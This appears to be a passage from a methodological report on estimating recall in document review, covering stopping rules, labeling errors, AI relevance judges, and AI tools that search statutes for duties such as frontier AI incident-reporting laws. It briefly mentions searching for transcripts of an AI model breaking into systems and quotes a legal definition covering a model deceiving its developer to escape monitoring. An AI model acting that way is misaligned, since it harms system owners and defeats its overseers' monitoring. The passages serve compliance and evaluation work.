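AutoStop draws each batch at random, favoring higher-ranked documents, rather than always taking the top of the ranking. It estimates the total number of relevant documents by adding up those found so far, each weighted by the inverse of its chance of having been drawn by that stage. A relevant document with a 5% chance therefore counts as 20. The review stops when the number of relevant documents found reaches the target share of the estimated total. A cautious version also allows for the estimate's variance.

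Li and Kanoulas tested the cautious version on three sets of medical reviews, 91 in all. With a target of 80%, average recall was 78–79% in each set, after people had read 34–40% of the documents. But only 37–47% of the reviews reached 80%. The average was close to the target because some reviews went well past it while others fell short, so a team relying on AutoStop for a minimum of 80% would have missed that minimum in most reviews.

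The software did much better with a target of 100%. At least 97% of the reviews in each set found every relevant document, although people had to read 63–66% of the collection. The software needed too much memory for a collection of 290,099 emails, so Li and Kanoulas split the emails into blocks of 1,000 and ranked each block separately. People then had to read about 75% of the emails, even with a target of 80%.

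S-CAL, a method by Cormack and Grossman, also builds sampling into the review. People label samples from successive parts of a ranking, and the software uses their labels to train itself and to estimate recall at every possible cutoff. Chao's estimator, which compares what several searchers found, is the same kind of method when the review alternates between those searchers.

Results for S-CAL vary widely. In the 2026 reanalysis, it was trained on 2,000 labels, matched the generative AI tool and could exceed 90% recall. In Li and Kanoulas's tests with a target of 90%, average recall was 89–91% for the medical reviews but only 4% for two legal topics. Li and Kanoulas had written their own version of the software and changed how it set the cutoff. A team should therefore test the software it will actually use, because a published result for a method may not apply to another implementation.

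### A comparison on 81 collections

In *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) tested 15 stopping rules on 81 collections that people had already fully labeled, mostly for systematic reviews. They simulated 223 reviews, each beginning with 500 random records, and checked every rule after each batch of 15 records. The table gives results for seven rules, using a target of 80% for those that accept a target.

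| Rule | Reviews that missed 80% recall | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| CMH, a statistical test on recent finds | 0% | 98% |
| QBCB | 1% | 97% |
| QuantCI, an interval based on the model's scores | 3% | 96% |
| Total estimated from the first random sample | 45% | 79% |
| S-CAL | 100% | 26% |
| Knee method | no target | 90% |
| Fixed run of irrelevant records | no target | 34% |

The fourth rule shows the problem with point estimates. It uses the prevalence in the first 500 records to estimate how many relevant records the collection contains, and stops after finding 80% of that number. Average recall was almost exactly 80%, but nearly half the reviews fell below that level.

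Many rules of thumb failed because the yield often fell to zero for a while and then rose again. Repke and colleagues suspect that the ranking model kept prioritizing one kind of record until it came across another. An unfamiliar kind of break-in could produce the same pattern, with a long run of irrelevant transcripts before the first example. The knee method averaged 90% recall, but in a tenth of the simulations its recall was 36% or less.

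CMH, named after Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, treats the most recently read records as if they were a random sample of those unread before them. Suppose a review has found 80 relevant records, 5,000 are unread, and the next 700 are all irrelevant. If recall were below 80%, the 5,000 would have included at least 21 relevant records. A random draw of 700 would have about a 4% chance (0.86^21) of missing all 21, so the team can stop.

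A good ranking should find relevant records faster than a random draw would, which makes the test cautious. This probably explains why CMH never missed its target even though the simulation checked it repeatedly. But the reasoning fails for a kind of record that the model ranks near the bottom, because reading from the top is less likely to find it than random sampling. QBCB's guarantee holds even when the ranking is poor, although the review takes longer.

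The comparison has other limits. One of its authors, Müller-Hansen, co-invented CMH. It left out collections with a prevalence below 1%, where stopping is hardest, and didn't count the work of finding QBCB's hidden records, which would have meant reading about 300 records on average. It also applied every rule to rankings computed beforehand. S-CAL normally selects its own records as it goes, so its very poor result may apply only to this adaptation. The rankings came from conventional classifiers and smaller language models, and large language models may produce different patterns of misses.

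### Stopping when the question is answered

Some searches can stop well before recall is high. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, looked at reviews of medical tests where the reader only wants to know whether a test is accurate enough, such as whether it detects at least 75% of cases. After each relevant study, their rule recalculates the test's accuracy and stops the search when the 95% interval lies entirely above or below the threshold.

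Across 135 questions about the share of cases detected, the rule stopped at an average recall of 42%, and its conclusion matched the one from the full evidence 93% of the time. For false positive rates, average recall was 31% and agreement was 97%. The rule checks its interval after every study, so it too can stop on a chance result. The first studies in a ranking may also differ from the rest. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) extends the idea by weighing the effort of further reading against its expected value for the decision.

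A regulator that has to show that a chatbot repeatedly produced a certain kind of harmful output could reasonably stop searching once it had enough examples, but the developer listing its legal duties can't stop early. The regulator couldn't use its examples to estimate how common such outputs are, because it found them by looking where they were most likely.

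## Checking the labels behind the estimate

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that people label the sample correctly. In the example of 200,000 incident records, the estimated recall of 84% depends on six relevant records that readers found among 1,500 discarded ones. If the readers overlooked another three, the sample contained nine, and recall is 77%. If three of their six weren't break-ins, recall is 91%. A larger sample won't correct either error, because the same readers will keep making it at the same rate.

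### How much people miss

Lawyers used to treat careful human reading as the standard that software had to meet. In 2011, Grossman and Cormack published evidence that technology-assisted review could give better results than people reading everything. According to the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), research of this kind was an important reason Magistrate Judge Peck approved the software in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012.

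Three more recent studies tested generative AI, all with software from Relativity. Omrani, Yang and colleagues (*Beyond the Bar*, 2024) gave GPT-4 instructions taken from the guide that senior attorneys had written for a team of contract attorneys in a live lawsuit. The senior attorneys then labeled 547 documents to set the standard, and they could see both the team's answers and GPT-4's. All the authors worked for Relativity or the consultancy Redgrave Data.

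In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026), Keeling, Mangum and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave ran Relativity's commercial tool, aiR for Review, on 1,600 documents from a client's earlier legal matter and compared its answers with those of human reviewers. An advance excerpt gave the tool's recall as 89% and its precision as 85%, but the published article gives 83.9% and 84.7%.

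Redgrave's June 2026 study compared a TAR 2 review with aiR for Review on 45,004 documents from a public opioid archive. The TAR 2 review showed 100% recall on a sample of its own discards. Keeling reports in *Results Are In*, on Relativity's blog, that the AI review took about 18 hours of attorney time, while the 24-person TAR 2 team took 1,123 hours. One expert set the standard by labeling 1,000 random documents without seeing the tool's scores or reasoning. According to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review*, the company that hosted the documents also supplied the review team, under Redgrave's supervision.

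| Documents | Who set the standard | People: recall and precision | AI tool: recall and precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118,534 from a live lawsuit | Senior attorneys who could see both answers | 55%, 91% | 96%, 60% |
| 1,600 from an earlier legal matter | The human reviewers | not measured | 84%, 85% |
| 45,004 from an opioid archive | One expert, working blind | 64%, 39% | 88%, 29% |

The test on 1,600 documents measured how closely the tool agreed with people, not how many relevant documents either missed. A relevant document that both overlooked didn't count against the tool, and one that only the tool found counted as the tool's mistake.

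The other two tests suggest that ordinary reviewers can miss a third or more of the relevant documents, but the figures describe particular teams. Omrani and colleagues note that first-pass review isn't always so incomplete and that quality checks followed it in their lawsuit. In the opioid study, the software may have made the team's errors worse. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that when a reviewer wrongly rejects a document, TAR 2 software also learns from the wrong label.

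The 55% figure depends heavily on 38 relevance judgments. The contract attorneys had rejected 86,479 documents. GPT-4 flagged 274 of a random 432 of these, and the senior attorneys read 90 of the flagged documents and marked 38 as relevant. Scaled up, those 38 represent about 23,000 (86,479 × 274/432 × 38/90) of the roughly 24,000 relevant documents that the team is estimated to have missed. For all 38, the senior attorneys could see that a person had rejected the document and GPT-4 had accepted it. If they wrongly marked half of these as relevant because of GPT-4's answer, the team's recall was about 70%, while GPT-4's would still be about 95%.

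Some disagreements over labels have no right answer. Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *NORMASTCU*, asked four experts at Brazil's federal audit court to judge whether documents from the court's own rules were relevant to 46 searches. Of the 812 pairs of search and document, 54% received the same label from every expert who judged them. On 18%, at least one expert chose "relevant" and another "irrelevant". If the search was "rules of procedure", for instance, one expert might accept every amendment and another only the rules themselves. The experts had received spoken guidelines but no statement of what each searcher wanted, so a written definition would probably have settled some of these cases.

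### Correcting for labeling errors

If a team knows how often its readers make mistakes, it can adjust the estimate. The true positive rate is the share of relevant records that readers mark as relevant, and the false positive rate is the share of irrelevant records that they wrongly mark as relevant. Together they determine what the readers report:

observed rate = true rate × true positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

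Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the example, the observed rate is 6 out of 1,500, or 0.4%. The table shows the results of applying the correction to the 195,000 discarded records, assuming the 4,000 finds are correct.

| Relevant records that readers catch | Irrelevant records that they wrongly mark | Estimated misses | Recall |
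|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 780 | 84% |
| 88% | 0% | 886 | 82% |
| 70% | 0% | 1,114 | 78% |
| 55% | 0% | 1,418 | 74% |
| 70% | 0.3% | 280 | 93% |

Overlooking 30% of relevant records changes recall by six points, but wrongly marking 0.3% of irrelevant records as relevant changes it by 15, because almost everything in the discard set is irrelevant. A false positive rate of 0.3% would produce four or five of the six apparent misses, and a rate of 0.4% would produce all six. At any higher rate, the formula gives a negative number of misses.

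False positives are easy to check because a second expert only has to reread six records, but overlooked records are harder to find because they are among the 1,494 that the readers rejected. A team can estimate the readers' true positive rate by mixing known relevant records into the batch. If readers catch 35 of 50, the rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%, which puts recall between 74% and 81%. This recall range doesn't include the sampling error in the six records. Even if 70% were exactly right, the earlier interval of 70% to 93% would become roughly 62% to 91%.

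The correction also assumes that readers do as well on the discards as on the known records. They may do worse, because a record that the search tool missed is probably harder to recognize than most.

When the sample covers the whole collection, relevant records that readers overlook distort the recall estimate less, because readers overlook both flagged and discarded ones. False positives, the irrelevant records that readers label relevant, don't balance out because nearly all irrelevant records are among the discards. In the earlier sample of 1,900 records, where the tool flagged 38 of the 45 relevant ones, a false positive rate of 0.3% would add five or six records wrongly counted as misses and lower apparent recall from 84% to about 75%.

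### Whether reviewers should see the tool's answer

In a blind review, readers label each record without knowing what the tool or earlier reviewers decided, because they may otherwise simply agree. Fernandes and colleagues describe an earlier collection of Brazilian court decisions in which an expert checked an AI model's relevance labels and found no inconsistencies. The collection's creators suspected confirmation bias, because people who review a ready-made label tend to accept it unless it is plainly wrong.

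But blind readers also make mistakes, and the tool's answers can help find them. After the blind review in the opioid study, the expert rechecked 151 documents that he had rejected and the tool had flagged, this time with the tool's reasons and quotations. He changed ten to relevant and, according to Cameron, six more to "borderline". If the ten changes were right, he had first found 73 of at least 83 relevant documents and missed at least 12% of them. Keeling regards this as evidence that AI can help an expert, and notes that the expert kept his original answer in most cases.

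Cameron objects that the study can't show whether the tool corrected the expert or merely persuaded him, because no second expert checked the changes. The expert also reconsidered only his rejections, so nobody tested whether the tool's reasoning could have led him to reject a document he had accepted.

Another problem is that whenever an expert settles a disagreement in the tool's favor, the tool's measured recall rises or stays the same, because the change either adds a find or removes a miss. The tool's recall would rise only slightly, from 64 out of 73 (88%) to 74 out of 83 (89%). The human team's recall could change more, from about 47 out of 73 (about 64%) to between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten added items it had also found.

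The expert never reread the roughly 770 documents that both he and the tool had rejected. If 1% of those were relevant, the tool would have missed about eight more, and its recall would be 74 out of 91, or 81%. Rechecking only the disagreements can't find relevant documents that both had rejected.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that readers first label the sample blind, then reconsider the conflicts with the original answers visible, and log every change. They also warn that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer and may make reviewers too trusting.

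The log lets a team calculate recall from both sets of labels, and the team should report both results. The second pass would be fairer if a different expert reread the disagreements in both directions, mixed with some documents on which everyone agreed, without knowing who gave which answer. Including the agreed documents matters most when the team is worried about critical items, because the tool and the first reader may have missed the same one.

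### AI models as judges

Expert time is expensive, so a team may want an AI model to label the validation sample. Recent tests suggest that models label too many irrelevant documents as relevant. Fernandes and colleagues gave the Brazilian documents to three models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini, with two prompts each. On the 360 pairs that the experts had unanimously labeled irrelevant, the models gave the same label only 48–77% of the time. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before answering made little difference to this bias.

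*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in four smaller open models judging short web passages. On yes-or-no questions, the models rated 19–45% of passages too high and only 2–11% too low. Shortening a passage without changing its meaning also lowered its ratings. Each model's confidence averaged more than 95% both when it was right and when it was wrong, so a team can't assume that having people check only the low-confidence answers will catch the errors. Larger models may be better calibrated, but a team should test that on its own records.

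The documents in these tests were harder to judge than typical discards, because most of them had come up in a search for the topic. A judge would have a much lower false positive rate on 195,000 discarded records, most of which have nothing to do with break-ins. But even a 1% false positive rate would add about 1,940 false misses to the 780 real ones, lowering apparent recall to about 60%.

AI judges can rank search systems in nearly the same order as people do, as their supporters often point out, while agreeing with people much less on individual labels. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) reports that the correlation between the AI and human rankings is regularly above 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. Agreement on individual labels is about 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes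 and Pereira, 2026) reports a similar gap for Jev, a model built to return structured decisions instead of text. Jev's labels exactly matched the reference labels in only 53–65% of cases, but its rankings of search systems had correlations of 0.90–0.93 with the reference rankings.

A judge can rank two tools correctly but get both recall figures wrong. Suppose a collection contains 4,780 relevant records, of which tool A finds 4,000 (84%) and tool B finds 3,200 (67%). If the judge wrongly marks as relevant about 3,100 of the records each tool discarded, the estimated total rises to 7,880, and estimated recall falls to 51% for A and 41% for B. The judge is still useful for choosing between the tools, but tool A's developer would wrongly conclude that its search had missed about half the relevant records.

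Those rankings also mostly use measures that reward a system for putting relevant documents near the top. When Fernandes and colleagues ranked 15 systems by recall in the first ten results, the correlations fell to 0.77–0.85. Each search had only about six or seven relevant documents, so a few wrong labels were enough to change the order. Labels from individual experts could produce lower correlations on this measure, partly because two of the experts had left many documents unjudged.

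When the judge labels the discards, overrating at least makes a search look worse than it is, whereas blind spots that the judge shares with the search tool make it look better. Suppose 700 of the 780 missed records use evasive wording that neither the tool nor the judge recognizes. If the judge makes no other mistakes, it will find only the other 80, and estimated recall will be 4,000 ÷ 4,080, or 98%. Yu and colleagues warn of a related circularity when language models both retrieve documents and judge the results, because the evaluation can reward the models' own preferences.

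Using a judge from another company may not solve this. In the Brazilian study, agreement between any two AI judges was at least 0.63, even when they came from different companies, while agreement between an AI judge and an expert was never above 0.53. The models mostly shared a tendency to accept too much. This shows that their errors aren't independent, though it doesn't prove that they would overlook the same evasive record. Overlooked misses and false ones can also offset each other. A judge that overlooks 700 real misses and adds 700 false ones would report the correct recall of 84%, and the team would have no reason to suspect that nearly all the records counted as misses were the wrong ones.

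### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

An AI judge can still help if people measure its errors. The judge labels the entire discard set, experts label a random sample of it blind, and the team uses the difference between them to correct the judge's total. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

estimated rate = AI rate in the whole set + (human rate in the sample − AI rate in the sample)

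Suppose the judge marks 3,900 of the 195,000 discarded records as relevant, or 2%. In the sample of 1,500, it marks 30 (2%) and the experts mark six (0.4%), so the judge's rate is 1.6 points too high. Subtracting 1.6 points from the judge's rate for all discarded records leaves 0.4%, or 780 misses. Recall is then 4,000 ÷ 4,780, or 84%. Without the correction, it would appear to be 4,000 ÷ 7,900, or 51%.

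The correction removes the judge's bias on average, whatever its errors are, because the experts' sample is random. But a poor judge makes the estimate less precise. If the judge flags 30 records, including five of the six that the experts flag, the two disagree on 26 records. Those disagreements are the main source of uncertainty, and they make the margin of error about twice what it would be if the team used only the experts' labels.

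A better judge can save a lot of human labeling. If the experts and the judge each mark six records in the sample as relevant, and five are the same, they disagree on only two records, and the estimate is about as precise as one from 4,500 human labels. The judge helps by showing whether the sample is typical. If it marks 0.5% of the whole set but only 0.4% of the sample, the sample probably contains too few relevant records, so the estimate rises from 780 misses to 975.

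The team can protect itself against a poor judge by giving its labels less weight:

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + weight × (AI rate in the whole set − AI rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the simple formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. For the judge with 26 disagreements, the best weight is about 0.17, and the gain is as small as that from raising the sample from 1,500 labels to about 1,700. The 2025 count of Swedish hate crimes mentioned earlier used estimators from this family. Rare items remain difficult, because two disagreements are too few to measure a judge's error rate reliably, and a sample with none would make the judge look perfect.

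Omrani and colleagues used a related method called double sampling. GPT-4 labeled 3,345 documents, which showed roughly how many documents in each group it would accept or reject. The senior attorneys then labeled 547 of them to estimate how many in each category were relevant. This let the researchers choose how many accepted and rejected documents the attorneys would read, instead of leaving that to chance. They chose the method because they couldn't afford to run GPT-4 on the whole collection, though cost would be a much smaller obstacle at 2026 prices.

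Both methods correct the AI labels only to the standard of the human ones. If the experts overlook 30% of relevant records, the corrected estimate will omit them too, and the team still has to adjust for the experts' error rate. The experts must also label records without seeing the judge's labels. If they see those labels and defer to them, the measured difference between the two sets shrinks toward zero and the judge's errors remain in the estimate. When the judge misses the same records as the search tool, the methods remain unbiased but lose most of their advantage, because only the random human sample can reveal those misses.

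## Searching laws and rules for obligations

A provision in a statute often doesn't contain enough to show whether it imposes a duty, because another section may say who must act or when the duty no longer applies. This makes provisions harder to judge than transcripts, which usually contain enough to show whether a model broke into a system. In 1982, lawyers at the US Justice Department began counting federal crimes, and after two years they could only guess that there were about 3,000. The official in charge later said that even several lifetimes wouldn't be enough to learn the true number.

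### Why one duty is hard to find

*What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, Stanford, 2025) gives an example from the US Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. One paragraph begins "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" and mentions agencies moving to "the Corporation". It is one item in a list of topics, and the text above the list requires the President to send Congress a plan covering them. A different section defines "the Corporation". The paragraph requires nothing on its own, so a tool that sees only that paragraph will probably reject it.

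Exceptions cause the opposite mistake. Utah's law on overpaid welfare benefits has a clause about agency errors that only stops the state from recovering its legal fees. A quick reader might think it excuses people from repaying, but another subsection makes them repay regardless of fault. Old rules can also stay in the text after an amendment. Vermont's code still prints a test for extended unemployment benefits that applied only from 1988 to 1993, next to the test that replaced it. Both examples come from *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026).

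Duties on one subject are also scattered. The US Code has about 33 million words in 54 titles, and 50 of those titles contain duties to report to Congress. Financial rulebooks pose a further difficulty. Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that provisions in different chapters may use almost the same words but apply to different firms.

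These features cause misses in practice. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *ComplianceNLP*, describe a system that extracts duties from financial rules and checks whether a company's policies cover them. They examined 17 cases in which the system had overlooked a complete gap in the policies. About a third involved duties that the rules only implied, and slightly fewer involved a chain of cross-references.

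### Retrieving a few passages or reading everything

Most AI tools for legal research rank passages by how well they match a question and give the best few to a language model, which writes the answer. This limits recall before the model reads anything. If 40 provisions each contain a duty and the tool retrieves ten passages with one provision each, recall can't exceed 25%.

The ranking lowers recall further. Deußer and colleagues tested retrieval on 13,705 passages from the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi's financial center. Their best system found 77% of the relevant passages in its top ten results, and a standard keyword ranking found 68%. They designed the system to run on a firm's own computers, so larger models may do better. But most questions needed only a few passages.

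A model may also treat a failed retrieval as proof that no such law exists. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, gave models the five best-matching sections for each question about state law. When a model judged none of the five relevant, its recall was only 12%, meaning it answered "no" to 88% of the questions in that group whose correct answer was "yes".

An AI agent can search many times, which removes the fixed limit, but it still decides when to stop. According to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the 2025 research agents from OpenAI and Google struggled with tasks that required hundreds or thousands of sources.

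The alternative is to have a model judge every provision. Recall then depends on whether the collection is complete, whether a filter removes anything first, whether the model has enough context to recognize a duty, and where the cutoff for flagging a duty is set. Guo and colleagues estimate that their system misses about 2.1 duties per 100-page document at its normal cutoff and 0.7 at a more cautious one, while false alerts rise from 1.3 to 3.7 a day. The more cautious cutoff is better for a developer worried about overlooking a law.

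### How STARA works and how well it did

Surani and colleagues built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) to read legal codes in this exhaustive way. It first splits a code into its smallest numbered units and regroups them into pieces of about 1,000 words. It supplements each piece with the headings above it, the definitions of terms it uses, any lead-in and any later text that modifies it. The user then describes what counts as relevant, and a language model expands the description into detailed criteria. A broad keyword filter usually reduces the code to several thousand candidates, although the user can switch it off. Finally, a language model assesses each candidate, outputs an explanation and extracts details such as the penalty.

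The researchers compared the results with three lists that people had compiled earlier.

| Task | Items on the earlier list | New items found | Precision | Recall of the earlier list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Sections creating federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

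They also gave the federal crimes task to three other tools, ran each three times and reported the run with the highest recall.

| Tool (2025 versions) | Precision | Recall of the earlier list |
|---|---|---|
| STARA | 98% | 99.8% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 89% | 14.4% |
| Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Surveys | 41.5% | 7.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 88% | 4.4% |

The paper's text gives STARA's total as 17 times the best rival's, but its table shows 1,983 provisions against 282, which is seven times as many. Stanford RegLab also gives the lower figure. All these products have changed since the comparison, and the 2026 studies in this section don't repeat it with current research agents, so the rivals' scores are weak evidence of what such tools can do now.

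Reading every candidate seems to explain most of STARA's recall. Without the added context and detailed criteria, recall on federal crimes was still 99%, but precision fell from 98% to 58%. The researchers suggest that crimes are easy to spot but hard to tell apart from civil penalties, and that other kinds of provision may be harder to spot. The additions made a larger difference to the extracted details. The full system extracted the offense and its penalty completely and correctly in 76% of sampled cases, compared with 28% without them. A developer could therefore have a nearly complete list of duties in which about a quarter of the entries have a wrong or missing detail, such as a deadline.

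### What the 99.8% leaves out

That figure's denominator is the earlier list, not all federal crimes. Researchers at the Heritage Foundation and the Mercatus Center compiled the list in 2019 by searching for phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned". A crime defined in unusual wording could be missing from their list and also fail STARA's keyword filter, and the recall figure would not count it as a miss. Surani and colleagues acknowledge that the two searches may miss the same provisions.

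STARA found about 1,466 of the 1,469 listed sections and 514 others. If the two lists were independent, the overlap method described earlier would put the number of sections missing from both at 3 × 514 ÷ 1,466, or about one. That estimate is hard to believe because both searches relied on keywords and could have missed the same oddly worded crimes. If both had missed 300 such crimes, STARA's recall would be 1,980 ÷ 2,283, or 87%, but the published test would still have given 99.8%.

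A sample of the sections that STARA rejected would have been better evidence, but the paper doesn't report one. The US Code has roughly 54,000 sections, so STARA rejected about 52,000. If lawyers read 1,000 of those at random and found no crimes, the rule of three would put the number of missed sections at no more than about 156 and recall at 93% or more.

Two other choices affect the figures. The researchers reread the listed provisions that STARA had apparently missed and removed the irrelevant ones. This was reasonable, since the lists contained errors, but it could only raise recall. They also counted a section as found if STARA flagged anything in it. The list of reports to Congress has 5,778 reports in 1,449 sections, or about four per section, so a tool that found only one report in each section it flagged could score 99.5% by section but 25% by report. STARA probably did much better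 than that, but the test didn't measure recall by report.

The third choice was to estimate precision from only 50 results per task. For federal crimes, 49 of the 50 were correct, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 89% to 99.9%. So as many as 200 of the 1,983 provisions could be wrong, and most would presumably be among the 514 new ones.

Provisions that every tool missed would lower all four recall figures in the same proportion, so the rival tools would do no better by comparison. People also missed items. In San Francisco, two city employees spent about two hours searching part of the city's code for commissions. One found 21 of the 35 known commissions and the other found 30.

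### Accuracy on questions and recall

Westlaw's survey tool had a recall of 91% in a later test, but it answered "yes" too often, so the higher recall doesn't show that the tool was much better.

The test was LaborBench, which Hariri and Ho built from a US Labor Department publication that compares the states' unemployment insurance laws in 200 pages of tables. About half a dozen government lawyers spend roughly six months on each edition. Hariri and Ho converted the tables into questions, such as whether a given state lets people claim benefits while they start a business. In the 2026 follow-up, Afane and colleagues put 1,647 yes-or-no questions to STARA and two commercial tools.

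| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to every question | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best retrieval system from 2025 | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the government's list | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, including every correct "no". Lexis+ AI was more accurate than Westlaw AI, but it missed 71% of the provisions on the government's list, and Westlaw AI missed 9%. Someone compiling a list of duties could delete Westlaw AI's false positives given enough time, but wouldn't see the provisions Lexis+ AI missed.

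Even the recall column measures an easier task than finding every duty, because each question names the kind of provision to look for. A developer that asks for all its obligations has no list of 40 question types to start from, and the duty it most needs to find may be one that nobody thought to ask about.

The corrections in the last row are the study's most useful result. STARA gave 181 "yes" answers that contradicted the government's list. When the researchers checked the statutes, they found that 135 of these answers were right and the lawyers had missed the provision. Another 44 were reasoning errors, many involving expired rules still in the code, and the other two cited the wrong state. Michigan alone had nine omissions in 31 questions. A team of specialists left out this much even though it revises the list every year, so a developer shouldn't assume its own lawyers' list is complete.

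The corrections raised STARA's accuracy by nine points but its recall by only two, because they added correct finds without removing any misses. The true recall may be lower than 89%, because nobody rechecked the provisions that neither STARA nor the government's list had identified, and any that both had overlooked still count as correct answers. The researchers, some of whom had helped build STARA, corrected only STARA's results in full. On three sample questions, seven of STARA's nine apparent false positives were right, compared with three of eight for Lexis and five of 47 for Westlaw. Full correction would therefore improve the commercial tools' results too, though Westlaw would probably still have many false positives.

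STARA's 69 misses show where an exhaustive search can still fail. Two questions accounted for 24 of them, including one on whether a state covers more nonprofit employers than federal law requires. States word such rules in many ways, so the keyword filter sometimes removed them before the model could read them. The original STARA paper had reported that broad filters could save money without reducing recall. That may have been true for federal crimes, which use standard phrases, but here the filter reduced recall. At 2026 prices, a developer can usually afford to switch it off. STARA also missed rules that Utah, Oregon and Nevada had put in regulations or policy documents, because it searched only statutes.

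How a user divides the question also affects accuracy. Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI 24 questions twice, once for all states together and once for three states at a time. Half the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83% with the smaller groups.

### Listing a developer's incident-reporting duties

Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) asks an AI tool on December 5, 2026 which laws in the EU and in US states with frontier AI laws require it to report a safety incident. The tool searches a collection that includes the EU's AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois. A correct list would include at least these duties.

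| Law | What triggers the duty | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | In force |
| California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force |
| California | Imminent threat | Law enforcement | 24 hours | In force |
| New York | Critical safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
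| New York | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| New York | Report made under a federal rule that the developer follows instead | The same state office | At the same time as the federal report | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
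| Illinois | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Law enforcement or public safety authority | 24 hours | From January 1, 2027 |

The California deadlines come from an analysis by the California State Assembly, the New York duties from the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), and the Illinois duties from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer first has to decide whether "in force" means today, because only three of the eight duties apply on December 5 and the other five begin less than four weeks later.

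The tool could miss a duty at several points, beginning with the collection of documents it searches. Counsel Stack's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* is a copy of an earlier version of the New York law. That version requires reports to go to the attorney general and the homeland security division, and gives March 19, 2026 as its effective date. A tool that reads this copy will list a plausible duty with the wrong recipients and effective date, and may miss the current duties altogether. News reports can cause similar errors. The Daily Herald reported that Illinois lawmakers had moved the effective date to 2028, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the law takes effect in January 2027 and only some duties, including outside audits, start in 2028.

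A keyword filter could miss most of the New York duties. Under the section, a developer "shall report" a critical safety incident, "shall disclose" one that poses an imminent risk, and "shall send copies" of reports made under a federal rule. Separately, a large developer "shall transmit" summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the tool splits the section into paragraphs and keeps only those in which a developer "shall report" something, it finds one of the three duties in the table, but recall by section is still 100%.

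It is unclear whether the written definition of relevance should include the summaries. They aren't incident reports, but someone preparing a reporting calendar would want them. California law includes a similar duty, according to the copy published by Sidley.

The tool also has to read the definitions. New York's reporting section identifies the recipient of reports only as "the office" and doesn't explain what makes an incident critical. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes the definitions. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Without these definitions, the tool can list the reporting duty but can't determine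 whether a particular break-in triggers it.

The EU duty in the table is in Article 55 of the AI Act. Article 51 determines which models it covers, and Article 3 defines a serious incident. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that a 2026 amendment postponed compliance for most of these systems to December 2027. A tool could wrongly apply that delay to Article 55. But the EU's rules on AI models became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). A person should check the amendment itself to see how it affects each article.

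Finally, the tool could find every provision and still merge two duties when it writes the list. The entry "New York: report within 72 hours" would look complete while omitting the duty to report within 24 hours when lives are at risk, which is the more serious one for the developer to miss.

A tool that retrieves only a few passages could also take most of them from one state and miss another state or the EU. This is a risk because Illinois modeled its law on those of California and New York, so the three have similar wording. Asking about one jurisdiction at a time would probably reduce the risk, since Lexis+ AI was more accurate with three states at a time than with all the states together.

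### Testing the list

A second list would reveal some of these errors. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is one candidate, since it covers incident reporting in all three states. With only eight duties, an estimate of the total based on the overlap would be too imprecise to use. If the tool found seven duties and the second list had six, the estimate would be 8.4 with five in common and 7 with six in common. It is more useful to trace each disagreement to the official text and find out which step caused it.

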